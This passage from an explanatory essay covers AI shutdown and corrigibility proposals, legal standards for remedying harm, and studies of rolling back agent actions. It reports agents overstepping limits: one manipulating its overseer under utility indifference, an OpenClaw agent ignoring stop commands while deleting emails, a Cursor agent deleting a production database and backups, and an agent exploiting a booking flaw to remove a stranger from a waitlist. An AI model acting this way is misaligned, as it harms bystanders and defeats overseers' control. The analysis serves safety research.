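An agent may also have a reason to keep its overseer from using the switch. Utility indifference, an older method, gives the agent a compensating reward when someone shuts it down, so that it neither seeks nor avoids shutdown. In an example by Carey and Everitt, such an agent obeys every shutdown request but manipulates the overseer, because manipulation increases its reward when no request arrives. The overseer sometimes fails to ask for shutdown, and the expected value to the human is −1/4.

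None of the earlier algorithms Carey and Everitt examined ensures shutdown instructability without strong assumptions. Their own algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions, but vigilance and caution depend on what is truly good for the human. If designers could write that down, they could just tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer or using tools that inspect a model's internal workings to detect lies. They also point out that shutdown needs a better definition, because switching off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network and may achieve nothing if it has handed its work to other agents.

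### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, turns corrigibility into objectives that an agent could maximise. In the basic model, an assistant can bypass the off-switch and act at once, wait for a human to approve or refuse the action, or shut itself down. Neither side sees everything about the situation. The assistant receives five scores, in this order of priority:

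1. Deference is +1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. Access to the off-switch is 0 if the assistant leaves the switch as likely to work as it would have been had the assistant done nothing, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything it states is true and −1 if anything is false.
4. Low impact is a penalty based on attainable utility preservation, which Nayebi adapted for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.
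5. Task reward lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower objectives can't make up for a failure on a higher one. For example, let B be 10, let the smallest impact penalty above zero be 0.1, and let the weights be 400, 300, 250, 210 and 1. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 800 points on deference and can gain at most 730 in return (500 on truthfulness, 210 on impact and 20 on the task). If it lies, it loses 500 points and can gain at most 230. Even the smallest impact penalty takes away 21 points, while the task can add at most 20.

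Nayebi proves that with gaps of this kind, the best policy in a single round is always to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. Within those limits, the assistant does its task as well as it can. If its learned objectives or its planning are imperfect, the chance of a failure is at most proportional to the error. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.01 points limits that chance to about 1%.

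Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an assistant can meet the corrigibility criteria and still do more harm than good on average. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant and shutdown is safe, but the five objectives don't make the human vigilant. In the clinic, the agent could wait for the manager's approval, leave her switch working and not mention the fault. Silence contains no false statement, so it earns the full score for truthfulness. Only the low-impact score could count against the agent, and only if somebody had included the patients' files in it.

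The framework also treats changing the agent differently from stopping it. Nayebi's 2026 version adds a low-impact term that penalises the assistant for altering its own objectives or getting people to alter them. If people change the objectives on their own initiative, the assistant incurs no penalty, because they would have made the change even if it had not acted. But if it reports a flaw in its objectives and people respond by changing them, it may be penalised.

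Nayebi extends the proof to many rounds. Any agent that the assistant creates must have the same five objectives, which closes Armstrong's subagent loophole by stipulation. However, the extended proof requires every margin between the objectives to exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

where the αs are the weights and γ is the discount factor. The margin for low impact can't be larger than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always more than 4α₄. It follows that γ must be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than 11% of an immediate one, which excludes most agents that need to plan. The guarantee of benefit over many rounds also requires the least that safe behaviour can earn to be at least as large as the most that one step can earn.

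Attackers might overwrite the objectives. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility, although an efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as a ready solution for current language models, because someone would still have to work out how to learn each score.

### Corrigibility as the only objective

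Ranking still leaves the agent with its own task reward, which the weights have to hold in check. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose removing that reward. The agent's only objective would be to empower a designated principal, the person or group in charge of it, to understand, guide and correct it. It would carry out tasks because instructions are one way the principal controls it. They argue that almost any other goal gives a capable agent reasons to resist shutdown, protect its objectives and gather resources.

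One of their examples applies this idea to reversibility. An agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal wants it open. If closing the door is a mistake, the principal can still let the food warm up later, but if leaving it open is a mistake, the food spoils and nobody can correct the error. The agent closes the door because the principal could still correct that mistake, and it tells the principal in case the reason for leaving the door open was urgent.

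Potham and Harms present a research programme with no experimental results. When Harms spoke to Wilbin on a podcast in October 2025, essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. Harms has also withdrawn his mathematical formula for the objective. The formula subtracted one measure of how well people's values fared from another. Whenever people's actions matched their values, as they normally do, an agent could score well by ruining the world.

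Much of the hope for the proposal rests on the idea that an almost corrigible agent would help people make it more corrigible, so that small flaws would gradually disappear. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this by comparing the development of such an agent to testing a cargo ship on a lake. Builders can fix every leak they find there, but the lake can't produce an ocean storm or ten years of wear, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs. Developers can likewise train away each fault they observe without learning whether they have removed its cause. According to the critique, better testing helps somewhat, but the benefit will probably run out before the most important flaws appear. Harms now largely agrees that without such a theory, developers would soon run out of visible faults to learn from. He still considers corrigibility a more promising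 target than full alignment with human values.

### Harm that comes before correction

Turner described an AI that hurts one randomly chosen person every day and does nothing else. It is corrigible because it never stops anyone from modifying it or switching it off. If people take ten days to trace the injuries to the AI and another day to switch it off, it will have hurt 11 people, and switching it off won't undo their injuries.

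Vigilance depends on what the AI will actually do, so a vigilant overseer would have switched this AI off before the first injury. Shutdown instructability therefore excludes this AI in theory. But real overseers have to find out what an AI does, and they would learn what this one does from the injuries it causes.

Turner's other example is an AI that isn't inclined to resist or manipulate anyone but acts too fast for people to correct it. If the clinic's agent makes one wrong change per second and the manager needs ten minutes to notice and respond, the agent makes 600 wrong changes first. Turner concluded that corrigibility isn't enough here but non-obstruction is, because non-obstruction depends on how people end up.

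The formal definitions treat speed differently. An agent fails Carey and Everitt's caution condition if people are already below the neutral level by the time it stops. Nayebi's assistant waits for approval, so it can't make changes faster than the overseer approves them. But if each approval takes 30 seconds, it can make only 120 changes an hour instead of 3,600.

### People who are not the overseer

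Carey and Everitt define shutdown instructability relative to one particular human. Suppose that on a bad night the clinic still gains 5, because the agent gets most of the work done, while the patients whose files it merges lose 55, for the same total of −50 as before. If the manager considers only the clinic's interests, she has no reason to switch the agent off, even when it warns her. If 30% of nights are bad, the clinic gains an average of 8.5 a night and the patients lose 16.5, even though the agent is obedient and cautious and the manager is vigilant.

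The patients could complain, but a complaint can fail at several stages. If a patient notices the error half the time, finds out whom to tell in 40% of those cases, and persuades the manager in 90% of the cases that reach her, the manager will use her switch in response to only 18% of the errors, even though the switch is perfectly reliable. The figure is zero for people who have no way to reach the overseer, who may have included the stranger on the waitlist.

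Making corrigibility the only objective can widen this gap. In another example from Potham and Harms, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They classify this as not corrigible because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's control. Their ideal agent considers bystanders to some extent; for instance, before fetching coffee, it checks that nobody will be upset if it takes the cup. But if the principal knowingly orders something that harms others, the objective itself gives the agent no reason to refuse.

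Potham and Harms call for technical limits on some harmful actions regardless of what the principal commands, and for research on agents with several principals. Carey and Everitt also accept that designers must sometimes restrict users' control. They suggest that a democratic process might control a system better than an individual would, though such a process could also make inappropriate requests.

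### Oversight combined with limits on impact

The purpose of oversight is to limit what happens next, so its defenders can accept that it doesn't undo past harm. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) treats corrigibility as a way to gain time during a period of acute risk and leaves open whether it would work as a long-term strategy. Turner likewise regards it as a means to an end. People can't easily verify in advance that an AI will leave their goals achievable, so they should keep the ability to correct it.

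Oversight also works better alongside a limit on impact. Oversight shortens the time people take to stop an agent, and an impact limit slows the harm it does in that time. If the clinic's agent could make only one change per minute, the manager's ten-minute delay would allow 10 wrong changes instead of 600. Carey and Everitt suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task penalty as ways to make an agent cautious without giving it a full account of human values. Nayebi builds such a limit into the agent's objectives and ranks it below deference, switch access and truthfulness.

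This combination can protect people who have no access to the switch, but only if the limit covers what they could lose. A penalty based on the agent's own options might not count the merged files if the agent kept a log. Nayebi's low-impact score uses features of the world, so a designer could include whether each patient can still get an accurate copy of their file. The proofs hold whether or not the designer includes this.

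## The case for judging recovery by what the affected person gets back

If an agent has already merged a patient's file with a stranger's, better oversight from now on won't give the patient an accurate file. Measures of people's power also count only future options, as in the example of Ann and Ben's workshop. Law and human-rights practice usually start from the harm instead. On this view, recovery is complete only when the harmed person is back in their earlier position or an equivalent one.

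Ann could make 16 things before the agent moved her tools and 2 afterwards. She would recover if she got her tools back. She would also recover if she got different tools that let her make 16 things just as useful to her, and Ben could then keep his 64 options. She would not recover if the tools were divided evenly, because she could then make only 8 things.

This standard also differs from H, which depends only on what the affected people and the agent will do. A remedy can come from anyone, including a court, an insurer or the agent's operator, so a person who can do nothing for herself may still recover fully. But returning a system to its old state isn't enough if she lost something in the meantime.

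### Irremediable harm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what governments and companies should do about harm that businesses cause. John Ruggie presented them to the UN Human Rights Council, which endorsed them in June 2011. Under the official commentary, which appears in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the people affected to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.

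Whether a change is reversible doesn't determine whether it is remediable. Nobody can mend a smashed vase, but its owner may be perfectly happy with another from the same shop. If an agent publishes a woman's diary, it can delete the page an hour later, but it can't make her colleagues forget what they read.

Irremediability matters before any harm occurs because, under the commentary, a company's precautions should be proportional to the severity of its possible impacts. Small companies usually need less elaborate precautions than large ones, but those whose impacts could be severe need measures to match. A two-doctor clinic, for example, couldn't use its size as an excuse for not protecting patients' files.

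The principles' section on remedies, in Shift's *Pillar 3*, also calls for procedures that are impartial and free from corruption and political pressure. It defines a grievance as a perceived injustice that makes a person or group feel entitled to something. A patient can therefore raise a grievance before proving that anything went wrong.

### The EU's criterion

The EU's AI Act considers reversibility when it classifies kinds of AI system, not when it assesses single actions. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses of AI to a list of high-risk uses. One factor it must consider is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical solutions available. The clause, which myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)* reproduces, then makes an exception. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or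 reversible". ("Corrigible" here describes an outcome that someone can correct, not an AI that accepts correction.)

The clause doesn't specify who must have access to the technical solutions. If only the operator can restore a record, the operator's tools might be enough for the outcome to count as easily reversible. The exception makes this less important where the harm is serious. Suppose the clinic's agent can move a misfiled test result back in two steps, but the patient has already gone a week without a medicine she needed. The agent's R is 0.90, but the outcome doesn't count as easily reversible because it harmed her health.

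The exception covers both a week of mild symptoms and a permanent injury, so the Commission needs its other criteria to tell them apart. But the exception does prevent a company from arguing that a harm to someone's health is minor because the software has an undo function.

When the Commission adds a use to the list, the European Parliament or the Council of the EU can block the change within three months, or six if they extend the period. Companies that build high-risk systems must document them, monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The Act also requires records and human oversight. These duties are meant mainly to prevent or reveal harm.

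The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this criterion. The amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026) make no changes between Article 6 and Article 10. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does postpone the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

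The amendments also give the EU's AI Office new powers over many AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model. After a complaint, the Office can investigate, order the company to comply and impose fines. But the fines go into the EU's general budget, and anyone the system harmed would have to seek compensation under another law.

### Canada's criterion

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that help federal departments make decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels.

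An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described decisions with little or no impact as reversible and brief, and those with a very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. The Government of Canada's current *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses looser wording, and the impact level also varies with the decision's duration and reversibility, the context, and the risk associated with the data.

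The department that wants to use the system makes this assessment itself, under a senior official. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to publish the result before the system goes into use. The level determines what else the department must do, such as notifying people, explaining decisions and allowing a human to intervene. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires outside experts to review systems at level 2 and above.

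Both descriptions of the tool treat reversibility as a property of the decision, so they leave open who must be able to reverse it. A department that can cancel a decision with one database entry could truthfully call it reversible, but the person affected might disagree if she needs a lawyer and six months to get that entry made.

Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the changes added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts to the questionnaire and made senior officials more accountable. Reversibility remained one of the factors.

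The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the previous November, dealt more directly with what people can do about a decision. The existing text required departments to provide any applicable options for challenging a decision. The draft added that these options should be "timely, effective, and easy to access". It also required departments to record complaints and use them to correct problems.

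The draft narrowed the duty to explain decisions by replacing "affected individuals" with "clients". Someone harmed by a decision about another person may not be a client.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an operator's ability to reverse a decision may do little for the people affected. The scheme used a simple calculation, not an AI agent, but it took automated action against hundreds of thousands of people. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Some of the payments dated back to the 2010–11 financial year.

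People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age explains that the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with what they had reported. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight. If earning that much would have reduced her benefit by $400 a fortnight, averaging her income produces a calculated debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, even though she owes nothing.

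The department could cancel such a debt whenever it chose and refund any money it had taken. But a person who wanted a debt cancelled had to disprove it. That often meant finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. Meanwhile, it could deduct repayments from people's benefits, take their tax refunds, or send debt collectors.

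By the end of 2016 the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism, but the government continued it until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The department's software would have passed a reversibility check throughout those three years.

A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $1,970 each. Refunding that amount doesn't always put a person back where they were. The Royal Commission found that people had taken out loans, used credit cards and run down their retirement savings to pay.

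Suppose someone put $1,970 on a credit card at 20% interest and couldn't pay any of it off for three years. She would then owe about $3,400, so a refund of $1,970 would leave her about $1,430 short. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists $112 million in compensation among the scheme's costs. Split equally among the 381,000 people, that would be about $290 each, which would still leave her about $1,140 short.

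Other losses were not financial. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission also identified at least three deaths by suicide that appeared to result from the scheme, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. Cancelling those people's debts could not reverse their deaths.

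### Disputing an agent's action

Recovery often depends on whether the harmed person can get someone to review her case. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving every consequential action by an AI agent an identifier that anyone affected could use to dispute it, without seeing the operator's console or the agent's instructions. A colleague could challenge a message that an agent sent in his name, and a passenger could challenge an agent's change to a booking someone else had made for her.

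The affected person would see only the action that concerned her, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and the remedies available. The organisation would have to state who reviews disputes and what evidence it keeps. It would keep the evidence long enough for people to find out what had happened, but not indefinitely, because a permanent record of everything an agent does could be used for surveillance.

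Published work on agents rarely describes how to repair the effects of an agent's actions or how people can challenge them. The paper examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers, and found that 37 clearly described how a system records or monitors what an agent does. Only 2 clearly described a way to repair the effects, and only 1, which was about AI systems in general rather than agents, described a way for people to challenge an action. One researcher did most of the classification. Companies may also have procedures that they don't publish, so these counts don't show how many deployed agents lack such procedures.

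An identifier would help more at some stages of a complaint than at others. The table extends the earlier example of the clinic's patients, again with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Notices the error | Finds out whom to tell | Persuades the operator | Gets a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 50% | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| Notice with an identifier | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| The same notice, but she must supply old records as proof | 95% | 90% | 30% | 26% |

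The last row resembles Robodebt. People knew which department had sent their notice, but they bore the burden of proof. An identifier therefore needs to come with a rule requiring the operator to produce the evidence for what its agent did, particularly when the operator has the records or can obtain them.

The agent or its operator must also know whom to notify. This is easy when the agent has changed a patient's file, but harder for the stranger on the waitlist, because the booking system may have her address but the agent's operator probably doesn't. The paper doesn't test its proposal, but it suggests interviewing affected people and making trial complaints to find out whether those people can connect an action to a remedy.

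### Objections

One objection is that a safety criterion should help an agent avoid harming people, and a refund three years later is a poor substitute. The UN principles call for both prevention and remedies, because "even the most concerted efforts cannot prevent all abuse". An agent also has reason to be cautious in advance about harm that nobody could make up for, since the possibility of a later payment is no reason to risk it.

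Delay is harder to answer because even a full remedy leaves a period in which the person has to manage without what she lost, and some losses grow during that time. Paying $800 today may fix a missed rent payment, but if the tenant is evicted, $800 next year won't get her home back. The sensible response is to judge a remedy by what it would restore at the time the person can expect to receive it.

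Money can also make harmful actions look acceptable. Suppose an agent can earn its operator $500 by destroying something that a stranger wouldn't have sold for $2,000. A tribunal would value it at $300, and only 20% of people in her position manage to claim. On average, the operator would pay $60 and gain $440. Even if the stranger wins her claim, she is $1,700 short by her own valuation.

Counting only what people actually receive would correct part of this, because the low rate of successful claims would then count against the action. Valuing the loss is harder, because a tribunal may set a payment that isn't equivalent to what the person lost, while a person who sets the value herself has a reason to exaggerate. For some harms, it is better not to treat money as an equivalent at all. The EU's exception for health, safety and fundamental rights is similar in that it doesn't let technical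 solutions make such harms count as easily reversible.

The objection most relevant to AI agents is that they can't easily apply a legal test before they act. To predict whether a person will be restored, an agent would have to know who will be affected, what position they are in now, what they would accept as equivalent, and whether its operator will pay. The clinic's agent may have one second for each change, whereas the Commission can spend months classifying one use of AI and a Canadian department completes its questionnaire before a system goes into use.

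If a developer replaces the test with a simple instruction to ask the user before doing anything irreversible, the instruction has to specify for whom the action must be reversible. Without that detail, an agent running Robodebt could have followed it and never asked, because its operator could cancel any debt. Even if the agent had asked, it would have asked its user, the department, rather than the people receiving the notices, who had something to lose.

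People could do most of the legal work in advance by sorting an agent's possible actions according to whether someone could undo the harm they might cause, compensate for it, or only prevent it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends this, with stronger checks before actions whose harm nobody could repair. The agent would then only have to recognise which class an action belongs to. It could still get this wrong when the harm depends on facts about one person. For example, cancelling an appointment inconveniences most patients but is dangerous for one who has run out of insulin.

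## What rollback tests and reported failures show

Two recent studies offer evidence on whether undoing an agent's action helps the people affected. Waghmare and Sufi classified the actions of software agents and tested several ways of reversing them. Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents, many of which involved failed attempts to stop an agent or repair what it had done. Neither study compared recovery by agents with recovery by people.

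### Does restoring the earlier state restore the people?

Waghmare and Sufi sort an agent's tool calls into five classes, labeled R0 to R4. These labels are unrelated to the reachability score R.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The principal can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
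| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously |

The class depends on who the principal is. Suppose the clinic's agent rewrites an internal price list and keeps the old version in a folder that only the agent can open. If the agent is the principal, the change is R1, so the agent may make it and mention it afterwards. If the receptionist is the principal, the change is R3, and the agent needs permission first.

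Waghmare and Sufi assess the recovery mechanisms available to the *acting* principal, so a company using their scheme would probably name the agent, or the employee the agent works for, as that principal. It could name the patient instead, but it would then have to find out which recovery mechanisms patients have.

The scheme does give other people some protection, because R3 includes any change to access, credentials or availability. The clinic's agent would have to ask before removing the staff's editing rights, even though it could restore those rights in two steps.

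Asking for approval interrupts work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 runs in which agents did ordinary tasks with no attack. The rules would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler policy based on whether a tool reads or writes would have produced 1,895. Naming a principal with fewer means of recovery would move more actions into the higher classes and increase the number of requests.

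"Reversible for the AI Agent, Recoverable for the People Affected" also includes draft labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 31 are in R1 and 115 are in R4. If those labels are right, exact restoration is possible for only about 15% of the 203. But a reviewer who checked all 31 R1 tools kept only one in that class. He moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4, partly because he made different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and who might already have seen the change.

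The reviewer was a co-author who approved most of his ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions, so his labels aren't an independent check on the first set. Still, the disagreement suggests that a tool's name and description aren't enough to determine whether its effects are restorable. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but those marks aren't enough either, because they don't specify who has the authority to restore anything.

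In their rollback experiments, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to see what happens when someone else has since worked on the file. The first replaces the whole file with a saved copy. The second does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. They tested each method on four small text files in four situations, which gave 48 observations.

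| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the old file | Restores the old file | Restores the old file |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Postpones recovery | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Postpones recovery | Postpones recovery |
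| No saved copy | Agent's edit blocked beforehand | Agent's edit blocked beforehand | Agent's edit blocked beforehand |

All four files gave the same result under each test condition. In all 8 cases where someone had edited the file after the agent, whole-file rollback erased that person's work. The merge kept the later work in all 8, but in 4 of them only by postponing the recovery, which left the agent's mistake in the file for a person to fix.

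Whole-file rollback is the most reliable of the three methods at returning the file to its saved state, but it is the worst for the later writer.

The same conflict appeared in a database. An agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state but destroyed the row. A safeguard that checked for rows added later postponed the deletion and preserved them.

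In another test, the undo removed the wrong person's work. Git, a system that programmers use to record successive versions of a project, can step back by one version. An agent recorded a version, a contributor recorded another on top of it, and the undo command then stepped back by one. The contributor's version disappeared from the tip of the project's history, while the agent's stayed. (The contributor's file was still on the disk.)

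These were small tests on invented material. The four text files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the 48 observations amount to about 12 distinct tests. The later edits always came after the agent had finished and before the rollback began. No real person had to work with the results. The experiments show that an exact restoration can harm someone, but not how often that happens in an office.

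A company could find out whether its rollbacks erase other people's work by logging them, counting the changes other people made between the mistake and the rollback, and asking those people a week later whether anything was missing. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking that the mistake has gone and that later work has survived. It would also be worth checking whether the people affected could carry on with what they had been doing.

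### Resetting the agent and resetting the world

Some rollback features restore only the agent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its epistemic state and its world state. The epistemic state is the agent's context, the running record of instructions, reasoning and results it works from. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself. An operator can always roll back the context by deleting its most recent part, but can only partly roll back the changes to the world.

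Suppose the clinic's agent emails a test result to the wrong patient, and the operator resets the agent to its state an hour earlier. The patient still has the email, but the agent's context no longer includes the address it went to. The reset makes repair slightly harder and creates a risk that the agent will send the email again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that addresses the risk of repeated actions by recording irreversible effects to limit what a restored agent can retry.

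Zhai and colleagues designed their method for cases where a user changes the instructions while an agent is working. The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly undone. It reverses or compensates for that action and all later ones, then cuts back the agent's context. If the conflict is at step 8 of 12, the agent keeps its first 7 steps instead of starting again.

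In 1,008 runs with the DeepSeek-V3 model, the results were about as good as with a full restart, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the tools were simulated, so no email reached anyone.

The method counts an action as compensable if a further action can leave the world in a state acceptable under the user's new instructions. If the user is content with a correction email, the first email counts as compensated, regardless of what the patient who received it thinks.

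Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have effects the agent can exactly undo. They conclude that a run of n steps can be expected to include at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with consequences that nobody can avoid. That doesn't follow unless the agent uses its tools about equally often. If one tool in four is irreversible, ρ is 0.75 and the formula predicts at least 25 such actions in 100 steps, but an agent might use an irreversible tool only once. That single use could still publish a patient's file, so the ratio is of little help in judging how much people stand to lose.

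### Can people use the means of repair they have on paper?

If an agent closes a browser tab in which someone was writing, whether they can recover their unsaved text can depend on how they reopen the page. Waghmare and Sufi tested two methods with unsaved text in an ordinary text box. Typing the address again produced an empty box in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored the exact text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. When the page used a rich text editor, which allows formatting, neither method restored the text in any of the three browsers.

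A Firefox user can therefore recover a draft from an ordinary text box if they know the command. The researchers ran these tests themselves with two invented drafts, so the results don't show how many people would try the right recovery method.

The broadest evidence on real failures comes from Wang and colleagues. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents for cases that might involve agents, checked 950 candidates against the original reports, and kept 695. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of these, agreed closely, and then divided the rest between them.

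They classed an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved each time the system contributed, and as high autonomy if the system worked by itself between points of human involvement. They counted 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. They also sorted failures into 12 kinds, and a single incident could count under several. Four of these kinds are the most directly relevant to recovery.

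| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| People could see the failure but had no time to intervene | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| People tried to stop the system or hand over to a human, and failed | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| The people affected had no effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |

Failures of repair make up 4.9% of the low-autonomy incidents and 8.3% of the high-autonomy ones, but this difference may not mean that autonomy makes repair harder. Wang and colleagues warn against drawing such conclusions from the counts, which include only reported cases. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems.

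The search was also incomplete. The researchers sampled 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 more were missing.

The incidents are more useful for showing how repair fails. In the low-autonomy cases, repair usually required correcting a statement, such as the wrong date of birth ChatGPT gave or Copilot's false claims about the journalist. In the high-autonomy cases, it usually required undoing something the agent had done, which depended on whether the necessary data, access or place in a queue still existed.

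### Deleted emails and a deleted database

A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent start bulk-deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model operate a person's accounts and programs. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

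She had noticed the problem, had authority over the agent, and worked professionally on keeping AI systems under control, but she still couldn't stop it with the means she had at hand. Wang and colleagues note that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Ending the process doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

In several other incidents, the control that finally worked also came from outside the product. In one, a German man couldn't use his phone to stop his Amazon Alexa from playing music at full volume at 2 a.m., and the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

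Stopping the OpenClaw agent didn't bring back the emails it had deleted. Wang and colleagues describe those deletions as irreversible but don't report whether the email provider could have restored the messages. If it could, the deletions were irreversible only for the agent and its user.

A Cursor coding agent doing a routine task on a test system deleted PocketOS's production database, along with the backups the company needed to restore it. The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, it erased the database and every volume-level backup, the saved copies of the storage that held the database.

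A safety check made a minute before the deletion would have shown that PocketOS had backups. How much a backup helps depends on whether the same mistake can delete it too. Suppose a database and its backup each have a 1% chance of deletion in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If one token can delete both, and an agent that deletes one always deletes the other, the chance is 1 in 100, the same as with no backup. A safety check therefore has to determine what means of repair would be left after the action.

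Wang and colleagues use PocketOS to illustrate failures that leave no time to intervene. The case is good evidence that an agent can destroy the normal means of recovery. However, they don't report whether the company later recovered its data from another source, so the case doesn't establish that the loss was permanent.

### The gym waitlist

An agent removed a stranger from a gym class waitlist, and the stranger had no control over the agent. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) identifies the agent's user as Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, who wanted help booking popular classes. He was fourth on the waitlist for one class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking software let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it tested this by removing the person who was first on the waitlist. That moved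 Bird up to third, according to the agent's message in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026).

The flaw let the agent take away someone else's place but not return it. Fakti.bg's *AI Out of Control* reports that when Bird asked the agent to undo the removal, it replied that the person would have to register again and go to the back of the queue.

Suppose there were four people on the list and two places then came free. Without the agent, the first and second people would have got into the class. With the first person removed, the second and third got in, and Bird was still too far down the list to get a place. If the gym reversed the mistake exactly, the third person would lose their place despite having had nothing to do with the mistake, like the later writer in the file tests. The gym could avoid this by adding a place to the class or guaranteeing the removed person a place next time,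 but that would be compensation rather than rollback.

The story rests on Bird's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* draws on two reports, his blog post and an ABC News story. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, repeated in a public notice that the agent couldn't reverse the removal, but it was summarising the ABC's report. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* reports that Bird declined a BBC interview and deleted his post without explaining why. The software company told reporters that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Some readers of Schneier's blog doubt that the event happened. The story is a plausible example of how an agent can harm an outsider, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

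Better records would help with all three cases. Wang and colleagues found that neither public collection routinely records whether an outcome could be undone or who bore the consequences. A useful entry would also state who attempted a repair, what they tried, and whether it worked.

Companies can test their own systems for this before an incident. They could revoke an agent's access for a day, ask ordinary staff to restore a deleted record from backup, and count how many succeed. A company in PocketOS's position could also have checked what else its domain-management token could delete.

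### What if people do not know, or are misinformed?

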